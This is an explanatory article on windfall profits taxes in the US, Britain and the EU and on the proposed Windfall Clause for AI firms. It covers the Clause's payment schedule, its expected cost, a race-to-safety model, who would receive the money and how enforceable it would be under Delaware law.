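# Windfall profits taxes and the Windfall Clause for AI firms

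## What is a windfall profits tax, and what happened when governments tried one?

A windfall profits tax is a tax on profits that are far above usual because of luck or outside events, such as an oil producer's extra income when a war drives up the price of oil. The United States taxed windfall profits in both world wars and again during the Korean War. Since 1980, governments have imposed such taxes mainly on oil and gas producers, though Britain once taxed privatised utilities this way. In 2020, six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford proposed a similar but voluntary measure, the Windfall Clause, under which AI firms would promise in advance to donate part of any profits that are very large relative to world output. Others have proposed taxes on AI profits or public shareholdings in AI companies.

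Taxing a windfall is attractive because the firm would have done the same thing without the windfall, so the tax seems to raise money without changing what the firm does. Economists can say fairly precisely when that is true.

### Rent, quasi-rent and the reward for risk

The normal return is the return investors need, given the risk, to put money into a firm. If they can get 5% elsewhere at similar risk, a factory that pays 5% earns a normal return. Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or a firm in its present use. An oil field that costs $10 a barrel to run, including the normal return, keeps producing whether oil sells for $30 or $100, and everything above $10 is rent.

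Quasi-rent looks like rent after an investment is made, but investors must expect it before they will invest. Suppose an oil well is expensive to drill but then costs only $5 a barrel to pump. With oil at $30 a barrel, the owner would keep pumping even if the government took $24 of the $25 margin. But nobody would have drilled the well without expecting that margin.

A tax on pure rent doesn't change a firm's best choice. Let π(q) be the firm's rent when it produces quantity q. A tax at rate t leaves the firm with (1 − t)π(q), and since 1 − t is a fixed positive number, the q that makes π largest also makes (1 − t)π largest. For example, a firm whose options yield rents of 80, 90 and 100 keeps 40, 45 and 50 under a 50% tax, so it still picks the option worth 100. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* (2022) gives the same result, but warns that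 a tax that also falls on the normal return can reduce investment in the long term. A project that returns 6% before tax returns 3% after a 50% tax on all its profit, so investors who need 5% put their money elsewhere.

Luck complicates this, because a tax on the winners can stop investors from funding risky projects. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of returning 1,200 and a 90% chance of returning nothing. It is worth 120 in expectation, so an investor who can spread money over many such projects goes ahead. Afterwards, the one project in ten that succeeds has made a profit of 1,100 and looks like an ideal target for the tax. But if the government announces beforehand a tax of 50% on returns above 200, success leaves the investor with 1,200 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 700. The project is then worth only 70 in expectation, less than it costs, so the investor drops it and the government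 collects nothing. Any rate above 20% has the same effect here, because the project breaks even only if success leaves the investor with at least 1,000.

The same 50% tax does no such harm if the state also shares the losses. If the state takes half the net gain and bears half the loss, the investor gains 550 on success and loses 50 on failure. The expected gain is 0.1 × 550 − 0.9 × 50 = 10, which is half the original 20 but still worth having. The state has to pay out 50 on nine projects in ten.

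A surprise tax imposed after a risky investment has succeeded can't affect the decision to make that investment. But it can discourage later investment if investors conclude that the next highly profitable company will be taxed the same way.

### The American oil tax of 1980

The largest experiment with a windfall profits tax began as a political bargain. The US government had controlled the price of domestic oil since August 1971, and by 1979 oil from old fields sold for about $6 a barrel while the world price was near $24. President Carter wanted to lift the controls, but most of Congress did not. Many doubted that Congress would have accepted decontrol without a tax on the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. Congressional estimators expected decontrol to add about $1 trillion to the industry's revenues between 1980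 and 1990, and over $400 billion to its profits. Much of that would come from wells that producers had drilled expecting to sell at the controlled price. Carter signed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act on April 2, 1980.

Despite its name, the tax was an excise, a charge on each barrel sold. It took a percentage of the gap between the market price and a base price, which the law fixed by reference to 1979 and raised every quarter with inflation. Congress sorted oil into three tiers that followed the old price controls, and charged integrated companies ("majors", which also refined and sold oil) more than independent producers. These were the rates shortly before repeal:

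| Type of oil | Rate for majors | Rate for independents | Average base price, 1980 | Average base price, spring 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I: most oil from reservoirs productive before 1979 | 70% | 50% | $12.81 | $19.54 |
| Tier II: very small ("stripper") wells and the Naval Petroleum Reserve | 60% | 30% | $15.20 | $23.19 |
| Tier III: heavy oil and oil from costly recovery methods | 30% | 30% | $16.55 | $22.92 |
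| Tier III: newly discovered oil | 22.5% | 22.5% | $16.55 | $22.92 |

Congress used sliding rates to try to separate rent from quasi-rent. It thought that a higher price would bring little extra oil from old wells but might be needed to get new oil produced.

In 1980, a barrel of Tier I oil sold by a major oil company at that year's average world price of $32.37 was $19.56 above the base price. The 70% tax on that difference was $13.69, ignoring an adjustment for state taxes. The refiner who bought the barrel withheld this amount and passed it to the Treasury. The producer could deduct the tax from its taxable income, which saved it $6.30 at the 46% corporate rate, so the government's net gain was $7.39. In 1988, oil sold for $13.25, below the base price of $19.54, so no tax was due on a similar barrel.

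This calculation does not include the cost of producing the barrel. A tax of $13.69 was 56% of the profit on a barrel that cost $8 to produce and 84% on one that cost $16. Profit affected the tax only through a cap of 90% of the net income from the barrel. Unlike a tax on pure rent, an excise like this reduces the incentive to produce each additional barrel. American producers could not pass the tax on to refiners, who would have bought imported oil instead. As a result, domestic output was lower than it would have been without the tax, and imports made up the difference.

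How far the tax reduced domestic oil production is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service estimated the loss by multiplying the drop in the price that producers received by three assumed values for the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in output for each 1% change in price. With an elasticity of 0.2, the tax reduced production by 320 million barrels between 1980 and 1986, or 1.2%. With 0.8, it reduced production by 1,269 million barrels. The report's summary gives that upper figure as 8.0% of production, but its year-by-year table gives 4.8%, and the high estimate passed 8% only in 1981. The lost oil amounted to between 3% and 13% of imports. All of these figures depend on the assumed elasticities, so they are a range of plausible effects, not a measurement. The Service also judged that decontrol with the tax left the country less dependent on foreign oil than price controls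 without the tax would have.

The tax raised far less than forecast. In 1980 it was expected to bring in $393 billion gross over the eleven fiscal years to 1990. The government collected $80 billion, nearly $55 billion of it in 1981–1983. The net yield was about $38 billion, after subtracting the income tax that producers no longer paid and the tax on the government's own oil. The Service gives the net forecast as $223 billion in its main text and $175 billion in its summary. The price of oil slid from 1982 and collapsed in 1986, though some forecasters had expected $50 to $60 a barrel or more by 1985. Meanwhile, inflation pushed the base price up to meet the market price, and domestic production declined. In 1987 the tax raised $15 million, against a forecast of $52.5 billion.

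By then the tax raised almost no money but still required a great deal of paperwork. About a million people, businesses and institutions counted as producers, and hundreds of them might own shares in a single property. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, called it "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry". Congress repealed it in August 1988, citing the burden on the tax authorities and the industry, the lack of revenue and the growth of imports. The price collapse had already put many oil workers out of a job. The Service doubts that Congress would have repealed the tax if it had still been raising money. Defenders of the tax argued for keeping it in case prices rose again, since the government had already paid most of the cost of setting it up.

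### Britain's utilities levy of 1997

In 1997, Britain's Labour government instead taxed profits that companies had already made. Its Conservative predecessors had sold off state-owned utilities between 1984 and 1996, and many of the new companies had to hold their prices, usually for four years. They cut costs sharply and made large profits. Labour had campaigned on the claim that the state had sold them too cheaply, and it then imposed a one-off tax on 32 of them.

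The formula compared the price at which the state had sold each company with the price that its later profits seemed to justify. Counsel Stack's *Opinion of the Court*, the text of an American appeals court ruling on the tax, sets it out as follows:

Tax = 23% × [(365 × P/D × 9) − FV]

P is the company's total profit over the initial period, D is the length of that period in days, and FV is the flotation value, the price at which the government sold the company. The first term is average annual profit times nine. The government chose nine because it was roughly the lowest average ratio of share price to earnings in any of the sectors concerned.

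For 27 of the 32 companies the period was four full years, or 1,461 days. Since 365 × 9 / 1,461 = 2.2485, the formula becomes:

Tax = 23% × (2.2485 × P − FV)

Taking 2.2485 outside the bracket gives:

Tax = 51.7% × (P − 44.5% of FV)

A 23% levy on the gap between two values was therefore equivalent to a levy of about 52% on four-year profits above a threshold. The threshold was one-ninth of the flotation value per year. A company sold for £1,000 million that earned £600 million over the next four years owed £80 million by either calculation.

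The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this algebra in *PPL Corp. et al. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2013). PPL, a US company that owned a quarter of South Western Electricity, wanted to credit its share of that company's £90.4 million bill against its American taxes. The law allowed this only if the British levy was in substance a tax on income or excess profits, and the tax authorities argued that it was a tax on value. All nine justices sided with PPL. The opinion described the higher "value" as a fiction that the British government had built out of past profits, and likened the levy to a 1917 American tax of 8% on profits above the sum of $5,000 and 8% of invested capital.

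Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but pointed to the awkward case of Railtrack, which owned the railway network and had an initial period of only 316 days. The same rearrangement gives Railtrack a tax rate of 239% on profits above 9.6% of its flotation value. If Railtrack had known about the levy in advance, it would have done better to earn less, because each extra pound of profit above that point added £2.39 in tax.

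The companies did not know about the levy in advance, and by 1997 they could no longer change what they had earned. The levy raised about £5 billion, in line with the government's plans, and paid for a programme to move unemployed people into work. Whether it taxed a windfall is debatable. With prices fixed, the companies could raise profits only by running themselves better, so those profits were more earned than lucky. Investors who bought shares at flotation did get a bargain, because the sale price did not reflect the savings to come. But the companies paid the levy, so it fell on whoever held the shares in 1997, including investors who had bought them later at full price.

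### The energy taxes of 2022

The next British windfall tax came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when gas and oil prices soared. The Energy Profits Levy took effect on 26 May 2022 as a 25% surcharge on the profits of companies that produce oil and gas in the UK and its waters, and was due to expire at the end of 2025. Unlike the 1997 levy, it has no threshold, so it applies to ordinary profits as well as exceptional ones. *Oil and gas revenues* (2025), an explainer from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, reports that successive governments raised the rate to 35% in January 2023 and 38% in November 2024, and postponed the end date three times, to March 2030. With the sector's permanent taxes of 30% and 10%, the headline rate is 78%.

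The levy has raised far less than expected early on. At the time of the Autumn Statement, the Office for Budget Responsibility expected it to raise £41.6 billion over the following five years, according to a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. That forecast assumed very high gas prices. The levy raised £2.6 billion in 2022–23 and £3.6 billion in 2023–24, according to HMRC's *Statistics of government revenues from UK oil and gas production September 2024* (2024). *UK oil and gas revenues slide as North Sea operators withdraw* (2025), from the accountancy firm RSM UK, reports that receipts fell by £0.7 billion the following year. In December 2025 a Treasury minister, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2025), put the total so far at more than £11 billion and the forecast for 2025–26 to 2030–31 at £8.5 billion. Together these come to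 roughly £20 billion over the life of the levy, less than half the earlier five-year forecast, despite a higher rate.

The evidence on investment is mostly testimony from interested parties. The industry's trade body, Offshore Energies UK, predicted in *Government Budget delivers bitter blow to UK's energy workers and industry* (2025) that keeping the levy would "cripple investment" and lead to the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. RSM UK notes that several large producers have left the North Sea or sold assets there, many of them naming the levy as a reason. Harriet Cross, a Conservative MP for a constituency in north-east Scotland, told the House of Commons that forecast revenue had dropped by £6.2 billion and that none of this had to do with the size of the basin (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts*, 2025). Her second claim is too strong, because the Office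 for Budget Responsibility lists the remaining oil and gas among the drivers of production, along with past investment and outages, and prices were falling over the same period. Still, in theory a surcharge on all profits should deter investment, and governments have raised this one twice and extended it three times. Generous deductions soften the effect, because companies can write off nearly all capital spending in the first year under the main tax on the sector, so the state carries part of the cost as well as taking part of the return.

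Supporters of the levy point to what the government spent on shielding consumers from high energy prices. In the Grantham Research Institute's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of Energy Profits Levy*, Bob Ward compared that spending, £44 billion, with the £19.6 billion that all taxes on British oil and gas production raised in three years.

The levy was still in place in October 2026, during another price spike. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) put the peak oil price at $95 a barrel in the second quarter, with gas still climbing. The levy can end before March 2030 only if average prices for both fuels stay below set thresholds for six months. Its permanent successor, the Oil and Gas Price Mechanism, will charge 35% on revenue above set price thresholds, according to Deloitte's *Upstream oil and gas taxation*. That is close to the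 American design of 1980, which also applied regardless of what a barrel cost to produce, but companies will know the rule before they invest.

In October 2022, European Union member states agreed on a "solidarity contribution" that required oil, gas, coal and refining firms to pay at least 33% of their profits above 120% of their 2018–2021 average. A firm that had averaged €100 million and then made €200 million would owe at least 33% of €80 million, or €26.4 million. Governments could apply the contribution to 2022, 2023 or both, or substitute an equivalent national tax. The European Commission expected it to raise about €25 billion. One weakness was that the baseline included the pandemic year of 2020, when many oil companies lost money, so part of an ordinary recovery counted as a windfall. Because the contribution covered only those two years, firms had little time to change their investments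 in response, and any lasting effect would come from firms expecting governments to do it again.

### Known profits and forecast prices

The British levy of 1997 raised what the government planned because it was based on past profits and flotation prices, which were already on record, and nothing a company did after the announcement could change its bill. Revenue from the American tax and the Energy Profits Levy depended on future energy prices. Officials made both forecasts when prices were high and assumed they would stay high for years. Revenue from a tax on the gap between a high price and a fixed base also falls proportionally much more than the price itself. With a base of $20, a fall in the oil price from $30 to $25 cuts the producer's pre-tax revenue per barrel by one-sixth and the tax per barrel by half.

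A tax on past profits works best when investors did not expect it. An investor who has seen a government impose one will put some probability on a repeat, and is then in the same position as the investor with the project that costs 100. A tax announced ahead of time avoids the surprise, but its designers have to write the tax schedule before anyone knows how large the windfall will be, or whether there will be one.

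## What would the Windfall Clause require of an AI firm, and why would one sign?

The Windfall Clause is an attempt to write such a schedule as a contract, years before any AI firm has a windfall. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a "common good principle" in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity. A firm could act on this by promising to share all profits above some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, equally among all people. Bostrom thought the promise would cost almost nothing to make, since hardly any firm would expect to reach the ceiling.

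Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in a 2019 talk that the centre was working on the Clause to serve Bostrom's principle. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out the full proposal. The contract is between a signatory, the firm that signs, and a distributor, a body that receives the money and passes it on. It compares each signatory's profits with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The proposal aimed to compensate people who lose their work to AI, limit inequality, and benefit countries that could not tax the firm themselves.

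The Clause's proposers thought profits on this scale unlikely but not implausible, and offered their payment schedule as a "proof of concept". They wrote of the Clause that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted". They addressed only who should benefit from advanced AI, not who should control it.

### The Windfall Function

The Windfall Function is the schedule that sets what a signatory owes. The illustrative version works like income tax brackets, applied to pre-tax profits as a share of that year's GWP:

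| Profits as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% of GWP |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% of GWP |

The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is close to the American corporate tax rate of 21%. Before tax, a signatory keeps at least half of every extra dollar, so it always gains by earning more. Under Bostrom's version, a firm keeps nothing above a ceiling, so it has no financial reason to earn more than that.

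O'Keefe and colleagues work through the case of a signatory that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). They took the GWP from an OECD forecast and picked the profit purely for illustration. The firm owes:

- nothing on its first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the firm's profits.

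The amount the Function raises depends heavily on how many firms share the profits. One firm earning 4% of GWP owes 0.009% + 20% × 3% = 0.609% of GWP. Four firms earning 1% each owe a total of 0.036%, about a seventeenth as much. The Function raises large sums only from firms that each earn well over 1% of GWP. If AI makes a dozen firms very rich but none reaches that level, the distributors get little, even if many people have lost their jobs.

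In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, passed the first threshold. Its profit of about $111 billion was 0.13% of GWP, and it would have owed about $250 million. Apple came next with 0.07% and would have owed nothing. These figures use profits after tax, but O'Keefe and colleagues define profits as income before tax, so both firms' shares of GWP were higher under their definition.

GWP is now around $110 trillion, based on figures in *The Intelligence Dividend*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that proposes a clause starting at 0.25% of GWP. On the 2020 schedule, the thresholds would be $110 billion, $1.1 trillion and $11 trillion. Apple reported about $133 billion before tax for its 2025 financial year and Microsoft about $124 billion, so they would have owed roughly $230 million and $140 million, less than 0.2% of their profits. An AI developer that makes a loss would owe nothing,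 whatever its revenue or market value. O'Keefe and colleagues saw promise in a Function based on market value instead, because a firm can't push down its own share price without upsetting its shareholders. But a firm might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

The Function counts profits from any source. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference paper, had defined a windfall as profits a firm could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The Function has no such test, and it doesn't separate economic rent from the normal return. A firm with $30 trillion of capital and a normal return of 5% would make $1.5 trillion, and at today's GWP it would owe about $90 billion without having had a windfall.

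### Reasons to sign

Signing is voluntary, so the proposal depends on firms seeing a benefit in it. O'Keefe and colleagues expected a pledge to win customers' goodwill and help with recruitment. Staff at Google and Microsoft had protested against uses of AI they considered wrong, and in one study firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected a pledge to lower political risk. A government might hesitate to seize or heavily tax a firm that had promised to share its profits, and other countries expecting a share would object if it did.

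*The Windfall Clause* cites an awkward precedent from the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

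That company had the money in hand, whereas a signatory wants credit today for a payment it will probably never make. Customers and staff may discount the promise as heavily as shareholders do. The political motive looks stronger, because the threat of taxation or seizure grows with the profits, but a pledge can't legally stop a government from taxing the firm as well. In 2019 O'Keefe said the team had pitched the Clause informally at a few places and got generally positive reactions.

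### What the promise costs

The main argument for signing is that the expected cost is low. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year from then on if it did. They discounted at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms, and estimated the expected cost at $649 million in present value.

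There is a slip in the arithmetic. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay, which amounts to a discount rate of 11.1%. The usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1:

Their method: 1% × $488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + …) = $0.65 billion

Usual method: 1% × $488.12 billion × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + …) = $1.08 billion

They compared their result with the $414 million (in 2010 dollars) that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year, and concluded that the pledge would cost about 60% more. The usual method puts the pledge's cost at $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations. But both comparisons overstate the pledge's relative cost, because Gilead's figure covers one year and the pledge's covers all future years. At 10%, a lump sum of $1.08 billion is equivalent to about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave.

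The assumptions affect the estimate far more than the slip does. If a firm has a 10% chance of earning the same profits, starting in ten years, the expected cost is $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this problem and called the project time-sensitive, since a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign. They treated a firm's willingness to sign as evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon, so the firms that are easiest to sign up are also the least likely ever to pay.

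### Competitors that stay out

Investors might also avoid signatories. If two firms are competing for the same windfall and only one has pledged part of it, a dollar invested in the other buys a claim on more profit. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern because it could help the less public-spirited firm win. They replied that a signatory could pay in shares instead of cash, then raise new money by issuing preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the distributor's.

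This reply confused Larks, a pseudonymous commenter who had worked as an equity analyst for five years. In the comments on *FHI Report*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the Clause, Larks considered several interpretations of it. Paying in shares makes little difference by itself, because a firm can convert between share and cash payments. It can sell $1 billion of new shares to fund a cash payment, or hand over shares and spend $1 billion buying others back. Giving new investors a senior claim doesn't help much either, because seniority decides who gets paid first in a bankruptcy, and a bankrupt firm would owe nothing under the Clause.

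Applying the pledge only to shares that exist at signing would protect new investors. If a firm with 80 shares issued 10 more, it would owe at most 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%, of any extra profit. But founders could easily escape this version by selling exempt shares over successive funding rounds until the pledged ones made up about 1% of the total, then buying those back. O'Keefe answered that, according to later feedback, the best option was probably for the firm to issue "super-junior" shares when it signs. A trust would hold these shares, which would be worth little at the time.

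Such shares might be harder to dilute, but the founders would still bear a cost. Later investors would pay less for a stake in a firm with this claim on it, so the founders would have to sell more of the company to raise the same sum. The discount is tiny while a windfall looks remote, but it grows as the windfall gets closer, which may be when the firm needs the most capital.

Larks also warned that the pledge would make some worthwhile projects unprofitable. A project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% pledge, if the firm couldn't deduct the pledge from its taxable income. However, the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of GWP. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%, which may still be enough for investors.

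### A model in which everyone signs

A pledge that binds nobody until every competitor has joined avoids the problem of non-signatories. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) assume such a contract in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and work out when firms would want to join. In their model, firms have reason to join because competitors take fewer risks with safety when the prize is smaller.

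The model is based on an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several firms race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins, but more safety slows the firm down. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much a firm minds a rival winning.

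Suppose e is 0.5, and both firms know that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. It gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better by undercutting it. The race therefore ends with a 60% chance of disaster.

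Now suppose both firms have pledged half the prize, and they value each donated dollar at 80 cents. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 0.9 and losing 0.65. The rival has less to gain from skimping on safety, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it gives away half of what it wins.

Bova and colleagues' typical case has two firms with an enmity (e) of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Without a Clause, each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58 before it learns its capability. If both pledge the whole prize, they have no reason to race, the risk of disaster disappears, and each gets whatever value it places on the donations. A firm therefore gains by joining if it values a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With more rivals, smaller differences in capability or greater enmity, firms expect less from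 racing and will join even if they value the donations less.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, but their own equations imply that the leader often would. A leader that is ahead by at least e can be perfectly safe and still win, so the pledge only costs it money. In the typical case, the lead is that large 56% of the time. If firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, the leader would prefer no Clause to a pledge of the whole prize 64% of the time. Bova and colleagues reach their conclusion by asking whether the firms could agree on some clause at that stage, possibly a weaker one, which is an easier condition to meet than the leader wanting to keep the clause it signed.

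The benefit also depends on a large pledge. The signatory that makes $5 trillion gives away about 10% of its profits under the illustrative Function, and in the example above a 10% pledge raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. The model leaves out firms that could earn a windfall without risking disaster, and those firms would have no safety reason to join.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues outlined three bodies that could distribute the money. In the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to the projects that improve welfare most per dollar. The managers would live in different countries, and an outside party could have the right to sue them if they strayed from the fund's purpose. The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The Windfall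 Trust would give every living person an equal share, though each share might be small. The $488 billion in the 2060 example, divided among ten billion people, comes to about $49 each a year.

The Windfall Trust is an organisation that began as a project at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The project was to design a fund in which everyone on earth would hold a share and that would first pay the most economically vulnerable. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the institute was turning the project into a separate non-profit in late 2024.

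The new organisation has moved away from the original contract. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Trust, calls the Clause "likely insufficient for today's landscape" because firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Yelizarova still wants a global dividend but also looks to other sources of money, including equity stakes in AI firms and their suppliers.

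Much of the Trust's published work is now about government policy. The think tank CSIS calls the Trust a "policy accelerator" in the notes to its interview with the Trust's chief executive, *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* launched the Trust's collection of policy proposals for governments. In July 2026 the Trust helped bring 46 leaders from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington to plan for two different AI futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

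The following month, OpenAI awarded the Trust a grant to expand its working groups on AI economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and to start an international one. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the Trust's work among 14 projects that share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had also helped fund the 2020 report.

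## Could the pledge be enforced once a firm owed large sums?

A firm that earned windfall profits would owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year under a contract that earlier directors had signed, perhaps decades before. Its shareholders might ask a court to cancel the contract, and its managers might look for ways to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues examined both possibilities, mainly under the law of Delaware, where more large American companies incorporate than in any other state.

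### The case under Delaware law

Delaware law lets companies give to charity, but their directors must act in the company's interests. Under the business judgment rule, courts usually defer to decisions that directors make honestly and with reasonable care, and they accept goodwill as a reason for a gift even if nobody can measure it. The gift must also be reasonable in size. As a guide, Delaware courts look to federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income.

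Under the Windfall Function, the signatory that makes $5 trillion would owe $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profits, but any firm earning more than about 1.9% of GWP would owe over 10%. The only Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, which concerned a company's donations to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the gift and called it reasonable, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision. Neither court decided which figure was right, so the case offers little legal support for a pledge with a top rate of 50%.

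O'Keefe and colleagues therefore rely more on arguing that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. They compare the pledge to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options. He made over $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

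The argument depends on a windfall being unlikely when the firm signs, and that is harder to argue for a leading AI firm in 2026. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). A company's value roughly reflects the profits investors expect it to make. If all $852 billion came from the chance of making $5 trillion a year, a pledge of 9.8% of those profits would cost about 9.8% of the company's value, or $83 billion. The 2020 estimate of the expected cost was $0.65 billion.

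The real cost would be lower, because investors also value OpenAI for profits well short of a windfall, on which it would owe little or nothing. If a tenth of its value came from the $5 trillion case, the pledge would cost $8.3 billion, or 1% of the company. Google committed about 1% of its equity and profits to charity when it went public in 2004. The Delaware argument could therefore still hold if a firm's directors can show that a windfall accounts for a small part of its value, but probably not if investors are buying the firm mainly for the windfall.

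Directors of some AI firms also have more freedom than the 2020 analysis assumed. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, and Anthropic's founders set it up as one, according to Fortune (2026). Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so they could defend a costly pledge more easily than directors of an ordinary corporation.

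### Why a promised gift can bind

Courts don't normally enforce a bare promise to make a gift. A promise becomes a contract if the other side gives something in return, so the distributor could agree to set up charitable programmes and publicise the signatory's giving. Failing that, American courts can enforce a promise that somebody relied on, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. In a standard legal illustration, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five annual instalments and dies after paying two. The university continues its fund-raising campaign in reliance on the promise, so the estate owes the rest. The small payments due on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP would help, since a firm that had paid for years could hardly claim it never meant to be bound.

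Shareholders who object would have to act early, because Delaware courts generally give them three years from the decision to sue directors for breach of duty. Later payments under the contract don't restart that period. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year ship charter that the company had signed in 1986. The court rejected their argument that each year of the charter was a new wrong.

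Even a shareholder with a good case might fail to stop the payments, because courts are reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent third party. When the energy company El Paso agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan, a Delaware judge thought the shareholders challenging the deal would probably win, but refused to rewrite its terms at Kinder Morgan's expense. A third party that took part in the wrongdoing loses this protection. In the Revlon takeover case, the court blocked a friendly bidder's option to buy company assets, and its opinion suggests that it saw the bidder as a participant in the board's effort to shut out a rival. A distributor that the signatory's own directors had founded and staffed might look less innocent than Kinder Morgan.

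### Ways around the contract

A firm that can't cancel the pledge could try to keep its profits out of the Clause's reach. The simplest way is to book them in a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues say the Clause should therefore bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. That would not cover a new company that the signatory's founders own directly. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that paying the profits out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company can pay dividends only from what is left after its liabilities, and a sum due under the Clause is a liability.

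A firm could also sell its AI to a buyer that has not signed the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the firm would gain nothing, because the sale price counts as profit too. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and the Clause takes two-thirds of whatever it brings in, shareholders keep $1 trillion whether the firm sells it or not.

But this assumes that the firm sells after the AI has proved its worth. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of making $3 trillion in a single year, when GWP is $110 trillion. If it keeps the AI and succeeds, it owes $390 billion, so its expected payment is $39 billion. If it sells the AI beforehand for $300 billion, it owes 1% of $190 billion, or $1.9 billion. The sale saves the firm about $37 billion on average because the rates rise with profits, and it has swapped a small chance of an enormous profit for a smaller, certain one. A buyer that hasn't signed the pledge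 can afford the full $300 billion because it will owe nothing under it. To prevent this, the contract would have to forbid such sales or make the buyer take on the pledge.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that drafters could not hope to close every gap like this. In his admittedly invented example, a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape its pledge for one year, while even a lavish budget for drafting the pledge might be $10 million, a ratio of a million to one. In the "McLibel" case, two campaigners with about £30,000 fought McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million, a ratio below a thousand to one. Leike's $10 trillion is what the firm would owe under a pledge like Bostrom's, which lets it keep only its first trillion. Under the illustrative Function, the same firm would owe about $2 trillion at today's GWP,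 and the ratio would still be 200,000 to one.

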